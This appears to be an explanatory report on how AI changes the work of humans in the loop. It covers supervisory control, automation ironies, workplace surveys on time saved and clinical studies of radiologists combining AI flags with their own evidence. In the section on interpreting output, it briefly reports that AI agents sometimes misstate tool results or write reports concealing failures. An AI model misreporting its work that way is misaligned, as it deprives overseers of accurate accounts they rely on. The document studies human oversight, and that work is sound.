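# How AI changes the cognitive role of humans in the loop: analyst, supervisor and overseer

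## The roles of humans in the loop and where the idea comes from

A human in the loop is a person whose input or approval an automated system needs before its output takes effect. Keeping a person involved is a common response to the worry that AI systems make mistakes, on the assumption that the person will catch them. Whether that works depends on what the person has to do, which varies a good deal between arrangements. Engineers and psychologists studied this kind of work in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits decades before current AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from their research.

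### One scan, three roles

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding inside the skull. In some hospitals, software now analyses the images before any person does. The stroke centre in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* ran a commercial program that did this automatically as soon as the scanner had finished. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses as a worked example a similar tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that they are blood. The radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, opens the patient's scan and finds a flag on it.

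In the analyst role, a person works out what an AI output means, such as a flag on a scan, and combines it with other evidence. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study across several centres, found that AI services flagged 95.91% of scans with an intracranial haemorrhage (ICH, a bleed inside the skull) but also 12.65% of scans without one. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reported bleeds in 176 of 3,902 emergency examinations, or about 4.5%. The tools and hospitals differed, so combining these figures gives only a rough estimate. Of 1,000 scans, about 45 would contain a bleed, and the software would flag about 43 of them. It would also flag about 121 of the 955 clean scans, so only about one flag in four would mark a real bleed.

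The flag is a reason to look closely at one spot, but the radiologist still has to weigh it against the images and what is known about the patient. False flags are often easy to dismiss, but doing so takes time. One evaluation in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the software raised a false flag.

The same radiologist is also a supervisor, who sets an AI system's goals, checks its work, corrects it and takes over when it fails. A supervisor judges whether the tool is working, both on this scan and in general. A run of false flags after the hospital changes its scanner would be a reason to call the vendor. A scan with no flag is harder to supervise, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A supervisor who overrules the software can also be wrong. In the multicentre study, the radiologists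 found all 45 bleeds that the AI services missed, but they missed 12 others, all of which the AI services detected.

The overseer judges whether a system's use or action is acceptable, has the authority to stop it and bears responsibility for the result. Suppose the patient is a small child and the manufacturer tested the software only on adults. Even if the flag is easy to read and the software is running as designed, the overseer has to decide whether to use it on this patient, and has to answer for the outcome if that decision is wrong.

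One doctor can hold all three roles within a few minutes, or a hospital can divide them among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where front-line radiologists review the flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance. They call most of this work, including supervision, "oversight". The narrower sense of "overseer" separates the question of whether the system works from whether anyone should be using it in that setting. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person dealing with either question needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Their sharpest warning is that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means creates an illusion of human control.

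### In the loop and on the loop

The radiologist is in the loop as long as no treatment follows from the flag until a doctor has acted on it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. One person can have both roles with the same software. If the hospital let the software move flagged scans to the front of the reading queue on its own, the radiologist would be on the loop for the order of the queue and in the loop for the diagnosis.

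Much of the public argument over these terms has been about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It quoted the US Air Force, which expected people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

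The labels depend heavily on how much time the operator has. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence formally has a human in the loop, because it sends a recommended response to an operator, but that person has to decide almost at once whether to fire. With C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, the operator has about half a second to veto, according to Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare cited by Human Rights Watch. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to make a real difference. That seems right, and it applies outside war as well, because a person who has no time to form a view can do little more than approve the system's decision.

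Official texts still use the phrase "human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that US nuclear policy forbids executive agencies to use AI meant to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. According to DiNapoli, the phrase conveys some degree of direct involvement. It does not specify how much time, information or skill the person must have.

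### Supervisory control

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat closes a control loop by measuring a room's temperature, comparing it with a setting, switching the heating on or off, and measuring again. A pilot flying by hand closes the loop, but when the pilot enters an altitude for the autopilot to hold, a computer closes the loop and the pilot directs it from outside.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a general account of this second arrangement, which he called supervisory control. The supervisor directs an automated system by planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, without doing the task by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into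 detailed actions and summarise the results for the manager. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager needs to get involved. The structure stays the same when computers replace the staff. The supervisor's behaviour becomes intermittent instead of continuous, and it depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination.

The work runs in a cycle of five stages, which are easy to follow in the hospital:

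1. **Plan.** The department decides which scans the software will read and what it wants from it.
2. **Teach.** Somebody turns the plan into instructions the system can execute, such as the probability above which it raises a flag. Sheridan and Hennessy call this stage "instruct".
3. **Monitor.** Radiologists watch whether the flags make sense and make small adjustments.
4. **Intervene.** They overrule a flag, change the instructions or switch the software off and read unaided.
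5. **Learn.** The department goes over what happened and plans better next time.

The stages feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop. Intervening often sends the supervisor back to teaching after a longer delay, and the return from learning to planning is the slowest. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reworks the cycle for programmers who supervise AI coding agents.

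The list in Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, has six items instead of the five Sheridan gives elsewhere. The additional item, between monitoring and intervening, is discovering when the system fails or completes its task. It is worth listing separately because somebody can watch a screen conscientiously and still not notice that anything has gone wrong, and so not intervene.

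Two further points from Sheridan and Hennessy bear on AI. The first is that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real reliability. An operator who distrusts it will spend time checking its lower-level functions and, past some point, will prefer to do the job unaided. The second is an assumption engineers held at the time, that for most complex processes a human supervisor was far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the criteria for good control in them. Much of the case for putting a person in charge of exceptions rested on that belief, which was reasonable in 1984 but now needs checking for each AI system.

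### Four stages of a task, and what each leaves behind

Sheridan's cycle describes the supervisor, while a second scheme describes the task and helps explain why two people who both "work with AI" may do quite different things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate any of these stages to varying degrees. For example, a hospital could in principle automate the handling of a suspected bleed stage by stage.

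| Stage | What the software does | What remains for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Gathers the images and earlier records and chooses which to show | Make sense of them all, and wonder what the selection left out |
| Analysing it | Marks a suspect region and gives a probability | Judge whether the mark is right and what it means for this patient |
| Deciding | Recommends a call to the neurosurgeon | Accept or reject a ready-made answer |
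| Acting | Makes the call itself | Watch, notice a wrong call, and undo it if there is still time |

The jobs in the right-hand column call for different abilities. When software does the analysis, the doctor has to interpret its marks, and can do this well only by knowing how often such marks are wrong. When the software recommends a decision, the doctor sees a conclusion before thinking the case through, and has to reconstruct enough of the reasoning to know whether to agree. When the last stage is automated, the doctor moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", and speed and alertness start to matter as much as medical knowledge. The overseer's question, whether the hospital should be doing this at all, comes up at every stage.

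The three wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This is a claim about the kind of work people do, not how much of it remains. A job can change in character and also shrink to a tenth of its former hours.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the most influential argument that the work automation leaves to people can be harder than the work they did before. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong. The paper is a few pages long and relies on other people's studies, so its strength lies in its reasoning.

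Designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate that person from the system. But they can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose to suit human abilities. Automation can also make the hard parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Automation leaves the operator two duties, watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators' knowledge of the process also declines, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process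 works by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. This loss of skill, or the failure to acquire it in the first place, is called deskilling.

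Operators also need to know the current state of the system to use their skill. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness: knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no time to build it up and must act on very little information.

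The remaining duty, watching, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, drawing on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's work, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens on a display. This decline in detecting rare events as time spent watching increases is called the vigilance decrement. It is not a sign of laziness, and telling people to concentrate does not remove it. Plants therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers also make operators keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

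Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster and to more variables than anyone can follow, so no one can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if human judgement was too weak for the job, the operator has no clear basis for judging the computer's decisions.

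Bainbridge suggested ways to reduce these problems. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Computers could use methods and work at a pace that people can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so the argument is strongest where failures develop quickly.

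The argument about lost skill applies only weakly to a radiologist who still reads every scan in full, because they keep practising. It applies more strongly when a hospital lets software clear the normal scans unread, which is clearly tempting. In the *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, both radiologists and all three products agreed that 3,517 of the 3,902 examinations showed no bleed. These easy scans are the natural ones to automate first, but trainees learn what a normal head looks like partly by reading them.

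Bainbridge's operators make mistakes because they are out of practice, have lost track of what the system is doing, or cannot keep watching. Alert and competent people can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A radiologist with this bias might report a bleed because the software flagged one, although the images show none, or miss a visible bleed because the software did not flag it.

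## What people still do when AI does the task

Researchers have found that people take on plenty of new mental work when AI does a task, such as directing and checking the software. There is much less evidence that this adds up to as much work as they stopped doing. Testing the common claim that AI shifts mental work without removing it requires measuring both the new work and the old.

### Verifying, integrating and steering

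The most direct evidence of a shift comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, 97% of whom used ChatGPT. The researchers asked each person for three real examples of using it at work, preferably one of creating something, one of finding information and one of getting advice. They kept 936 examples after discarding vague and duplicate answers.

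Participants said they had done some critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They mostly meant making sure the result was good. A nurse checked a pamphlet ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetics against the hospital's guidelines. A teacher generated a picture about hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers, and rewrote the prompt.

Participants also compared how much effort six mental activities took with and without AI. The activities come from Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of learning goals. The percentages exclude cases where a participant thought the activity did not apply.

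| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort | Shift in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% | From gathering information to verifying it |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% | From gathering information to verifying it |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% | From solving problems to integrating answers |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% | From doing tasks to stewarding them |
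| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% | From doing tasks to stewarding them |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 29% | 16% | From doing tasks to stewarding them |

Lee and colleagues derived the shifts in the last column from participants' written explanations. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws lost time verifying its answers, because they included made-up material that supported whatever the lawyer was arguing. Another participant found that fitting generated code into existing code took more effort than writing the new code from scratch. The researchers use "stewardship" to mean turning intentions into prompts, steering the answers and judging them, while staying accountable for the work. Verifying and integrating answers is the analyst's work, and stewardship is close to the supervisor's role.

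AI does create new work for people, but the percentages show a much larger reduction in effort. Even for evaluation, where a shift towards checking should be most visible, people reported less effort more than three times as often as more effort. The written answers show a similar pattern. While 111 participants mentioned that AI made information easier to find, 56 mentioned having to verify it. For problem-solving, 77 mentioned the help of tailored solutions and 19 mentioned the extra effort of making them fit.

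Participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, with the odds about half as high for each extra point on a five-point scale. Participants with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to report it, with the odds about 30% higher per point. People who trusted the AI also reported less effort in five of the six activities, while self-confident people reported more effort in applying and evaluating its answers. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused these patterns. Expertise may let people see more that needs checking, or people may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where there was little to check.

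These results are self-reported, so someone who reported less effort may have thought just as hard with better support, handed the thinking to the AI, or thought less. Some participants seem to have confused saving effort in general with saving effort on critical thinking, especially when they liked the answer. Nobody tested whether their checks caught any mistakes. Participants also picked their own examples, so 59% is not the share of all AI use at work that receives critical thought. The survey covered only tasks that people still do with AI, so it missed any they no longer do at all.

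### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses records of work instead of recollections. It analyses about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming, which carries out many steps by itself, including reading files, writing code and running commands.

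On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in their sessions with Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified them and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. A typical session had only about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt.

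This division of labour is clear, but it does not show that effort moved from execution into planning. A programmer working alone makes every decision of both kinds, so the user of an agent has given up some of the planning as well as most of the execution. The percentages are also shares of decisions and do not measure time or mental effort. For an accountant who could never have written the program, no work has moved, because the whole session is work the accountant would not otherwise have done.

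It can also be difficult to tell who made a decision. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes carrying out the steps of a task from governing it, which includes setting the goal and criteria and making the final judgement. A person can carry out many steps while accepting the AI's framing of the problem. Similarly, a user who types "yes" to a plan that Claude drafted has approved it but may have contributed little to it.

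There is better evidence that users' expertise makes a difference. Claude rated each user's expertise on the task from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert by knowing exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. By the strictest measure, a session succeeded if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

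Experts also did better when something went wrong. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' and 4% of the novices' still ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

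Anthropic sells the product it studied and used its own model to classify the sessions. The researchers compared sessions of similar kind and value, which rules out some explanations for the expertise gap. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Automatic records supported the labels for whether a session changed code, but they cannot confirm who made a decision.

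The study also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap, since people probably do least when the agent runs without them. The 70% figure applies only to work where somebody was there to plan. Even in interactive use, some people let software approve the agent's actions automatically.

### Jobs that changed and jobs that went

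The shift towards supervision is easy to find in companies. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than twenty mostly large companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, the team conducted dozens of interviews and met with more than 50 organisations.

Armstrong and Shah found that workers' roles moved from executing tasks to supervising them. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, tried a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit, instead of writing them from scratch. An insurer wanted its field agents to review summaries of the relevant rules instead of searching the manuals themselves. Some customer service workers went from talking to customers to overseeing a bot's conversations. Armstrong and Shah compare this shift to what happened to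 machinists when milling machines became computer-controlled.

The new roles differ a lot in quality. Nuclear plant operators supervise automation in jobs that pay well and are widely considered interesting, while people who watch factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range with generative AI, from tedious review of its output to skilled troubleshooting. They found no consistent effect on how much skill the work required. Many of their interviewees were managers, and some of the changes were only planned, so the study is better evidence of how companies reorganise work than of what the work is like.

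In twelve of the fourteen early applications that Armstrong and Shah list, the output goes to a worker who can review or use it. The other two, which handle routine questions from employees to the personnel department and from customers to a service desk, remove some human work. The software can answer the easy questions without anyone writing or approving the reply, and pass only the harder ones to a person.

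Mass General Brigham had experimented with sending recordings of patient visits to an office abroad, where medical professionals typed up a note and added billing codes. The doctor then checked and approved the note. Under the new plan, AI would write the note and the doctor would still check it. The doctor's work would barely change, but the office abroad would lose all of this work. Studies that look for a shift among the people who remain can easily miss this kind of loss, because they would still find a doctor checking the notes.

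### Hours saved and hours spent tending AI

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) popularised the word "botsitting" for the work of making AI output usable. Glean, which sells AI software to companies, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who worked mostly on computers. The workers estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week botsitting.

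According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, the largest parts of botsitting were giving the AI context (2.3 hours), supervising its output (2.2 hours) and debugging its mistakes (1.7 hours). Giving context might mean telling the AI which of several forecasts is final, or whether "Q3" refers to the calendar or financial year. People spent 37% of their time with AI on botsitting, 36% on producing work, and the rest on learning the tools and building agents.

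Taken at face value, these numbers show that AI saved people time overall rather than only moving work around. They saved a net 4.6 hours if their 11 hours did not already account for botsitting, and the full 11 if it did. Some of the 6.4 hours may not be new work, because a human assistant would also need to know which forecast to use. In *Botsitting*, which discusses a journal article Crick co-wrote, Crick (2026) treats this labour as what makes AI output reliable and valuable to an organisation. On this view, botsitting is often part of doing the job properly, although employers rarely count it.

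The exact figures may be wrong, because people are unlikely to know how many hours a week they would have spent without AI. Glean also has a commercial interest in the result, since it attributes the lost time largely to a lack of context and sells products that supply AI with a company's context.

Other surveys found much smaller savings. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025 for the Bank of Korea. They asked how AI had changed the time particular tasks took, which is easier to answer than how it had changed the whole week. People who had used AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half saw no change, a few saved more than 20%, and a small group took longer.

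The time AI saves also varies widely among workers in the United States. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 33% said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These workers may have handed over a large part of their job, while most others have handed over little or nothing.

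The time people spend on corrections may fall as the tools improve. The share of Anthropic's coding sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code dropped from 33% to 19% in about half a year, though some of that drop could reflect people using the agent for other kinds of work.

### Whether the working day gets longer

When AI saves time on a task, people can rest, produce more or take on something else. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved and the change in their output. They conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, which would mean that AI removed some work and nothing replaced it. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because rough estimates of both quantities could hide a real link.

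Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw the opposite at a technology company with 200 employees. Ye told Laura Counts that the study involved eight months of observation and more than 40 interviews. Employees took on tasks that others would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and worked on several things at once. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' description of people writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, or running several agents in parallel.

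Watching people work avoids some of the problems of asking them to remember, but a study of one technology company is weak evidence about offices in general. Checking was also only part of the extra work there. People filled their days by attempting more, because each piece of work had become easier to start. The workday can therefore get longer or more intense even if AI reduces the human work in each task.

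Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for the same pattern across many occupations, using diaries of how people spent their time from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Suggested reasons include higher productivity, which makes an extra hour of work more worthwhile, and AI tools that make it easier for employers to monitor staff. Exposure is measured by occupation, so we can't tell from it whether a given person used AI. The diaries also end about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

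Randomised trials give firmer evidence on a narrower point. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) compared more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, some with access to Microsoft's AI assistant for office software and some without. Those with Copilot spent less time on email but replied to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. Their time in meetings did not fall in the same way. The researchers suspect that automatic summaries made meetings more useful, and that people were as likely to add meetings as to cut them.

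The comparison has limits. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Immorlica, 2025), which describes a Copilot trial at 66 firms, notes that workers in both groups may have used other AI tools such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures what Copilot adds and may understate the overall effect of AI. Microsoft also sells Copilot, and the trial ended in October 2024, before coding agents like those in Anthropic's study were widely used.

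Employers partly determine what happens to the time saved. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,068 American workers for Hubstaff, a company that sells time-tracking software. Of those who used AI, 46% said their employers expected them to do more work afterwards, and 26% said they spent the time saved on extra tasks.

### Checks that nobody makes

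Effort shifts from doing to checking only if somebody does the checking. Lee and colleagues' participants reported no critical thinking in about four out of ten examples. When explaining why, 83 of the 319 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial, and 44 said they had no time. A sales worker with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team, which is sensible as long as those colleagues do it.

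When AI does a task, people can skip some checking and correction without any loss. For example, someone who generates an image as a rough visual reference doesn't need to correct its details. In other cases, people skipped checks that were still necessary. In Glean's survey, 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 12% said they knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong. Glean's headline figure, that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", is less informative because it appears to include people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes, and neither shows that their work went unchecked.

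Workers seem less likely to behave this way when their employer measures quality as well as productivity. At organisations that measured only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one of these behaviours, compared with 64% at organisations that measured both. This is only a correlation, and the behaviours were common in both groups.

Some people would struggle to check or correct AI's answers even with more time. In Lee and colleagues' study, 58 participants described difficulties in inspecting the answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject to tell whether an answer was right. Others knew that something was wrong but could not fix it. One of them received complaints from colleagues about a document written with ChatGPT and still did not know how to improve it.

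## Interpreting AI output: the work of the analyst

To interpret an AI system's output, an analyst needs to know what the system measured, what it left out and how often it is right. The analyst also needs to relate the result to what they already know, which experienced professionals can do badly even when the AI is good.

### What different outputs leave out

Even a score, which looks like the simplest output to read, can be misread. CheXpert, a research program for chest X-rays, gives a probability for each of fourteen findings, including airspace opacity, a patch on the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. As Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a patient with such a patch and a persistent cough probably has pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. CheXpert works from the image alone, so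 both patients could get the same score, and a doctor would be wrong to read it as the chance of pneumonia.

A ranked list orders items but doesn't show how serious each one is. The top alert in a security team's queue may be harmless on a quiet day, while on a bad day even the fortieth may be a real attack. The analyst needs some idea of how far down the list the real cases go, and whether anyone checks below that point.

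Omissions are the main difficulty with a written summary, because nothing on the page marks them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. A reader can check a stated fact against its source, but to find an omission, they have to go through the source or already know what should be there.

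An AI agent reports on its own work, so the analyst also has to check whether the work happened as described. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that agents sometimes misstate what a tool returned or write reports that conceal failures. It also cites studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

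### Combining a flag with one's own evidence

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a condition, and an AI system is right 90% of the time, both for patients who have it and for those who do not. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition, and the system flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who do not have it. Half of the 180 flagged patients have the condition, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having it.

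Now the doctor examines a flagged patient and finds a sign that is three times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. Odds make the two pieces of evidence easy to combine. Before any evidence, the odds that the patient has the condition are 1 to 9. A flag is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even. If the sign is independent of the flag, it then multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Independent means that the sign is as common in patients the system flagged as in those it didn't, both among patients who have the condition and among those who do not.

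But if the sign is a shadow on the X-ray, and the system has already used everything the doctor saw, the doctor's reading adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. The flag, the sign and the accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so the doctor can tell them apart only by knowing what the system based its flag on. An analyst therefore has to judge how much the system's evidence overlaps with their own, as well as accuracy.

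Misjudging the overlap can make a useful flag harmful. Suppose the doctor would operate only if the chance of disease were above 60%. The shadow alone gives odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, so the doctor would not operate. With the flag, a doctor who counts the shadow twice estimates a 75% chance and operates, although the evidence supports only 50%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. In the model, AI advice improves a person's decisions only if the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from misusing it. When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from the advice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much stronger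 one helps. When the overlap is high, the best arrangement is for the person to decide without AI advice or, once the AI is good enough, for the AI to decide alone.

In the model, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. The model shows what follows if people ignore the overlap, but testing whether they do requires an experiment.

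### How radiologists combined the two

Agarwal and colleagues ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw CheXpert's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some of them read the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of the same case.

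No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Perfectly combining its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants.

In practice, access to the AI predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. The predictions improved accuracy when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability and reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out.

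To find out what the radiologists were doing, the researchers fitted a formula to their answers. Written in odds, it is:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's factor)^b

The AI's factor is the number by which its result multiplies the odds, like the nine in the clinic example. Someone who updates correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and uses a factor that reflects only what the AI adds to their own reading. The version that best fitted the radiologists had *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, with a factor calculated as if the AI's evidence were entirely separate from their own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs.

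This can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI, working from the same image, puts it at 30%. If anything, the radiologist should lower their estimate a little. But 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will raise their estimate, to about 50% with the estimated weights. The real radiologists' estimates also rose on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them.

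The two errors partly offset each other. A radiologist who ignored the overlap but gave the AI full weight would have reached 72% in the same case. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about overlap could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. They studied an AI that gives only probabilities, and they warn that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI. They also now state their main result more firmly. An earlier abstract of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* said AI predictions do "not always improve performance", while the August 2026 version says they do not improve it on average.

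A reanalysis of the same data is slightly more favourable to the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted all fifteen findings with AI predictions instead of only the two main ones, and found that accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%, which removes about one error in twenty. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more, though the link was not statistically clear in every subset of the data. A plausible reason is that knowing when you are likely to be wrong helps you decide when to rely on advice.

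Underweighting also occurs among people who aren't radiologists and with advice that isn't numerical. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave too little weight to a recommendation that came without a probability.

Experience with a tool may change how people treat its output. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its flags at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how reliable the flags were or just got used to agreeing with them, and the rejection rate can't show which.

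### Explanations, citations and confidence figures

One obvious remedy is for the AI to show its reasons. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this by giving high-school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working out an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's accuracy rates.

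| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

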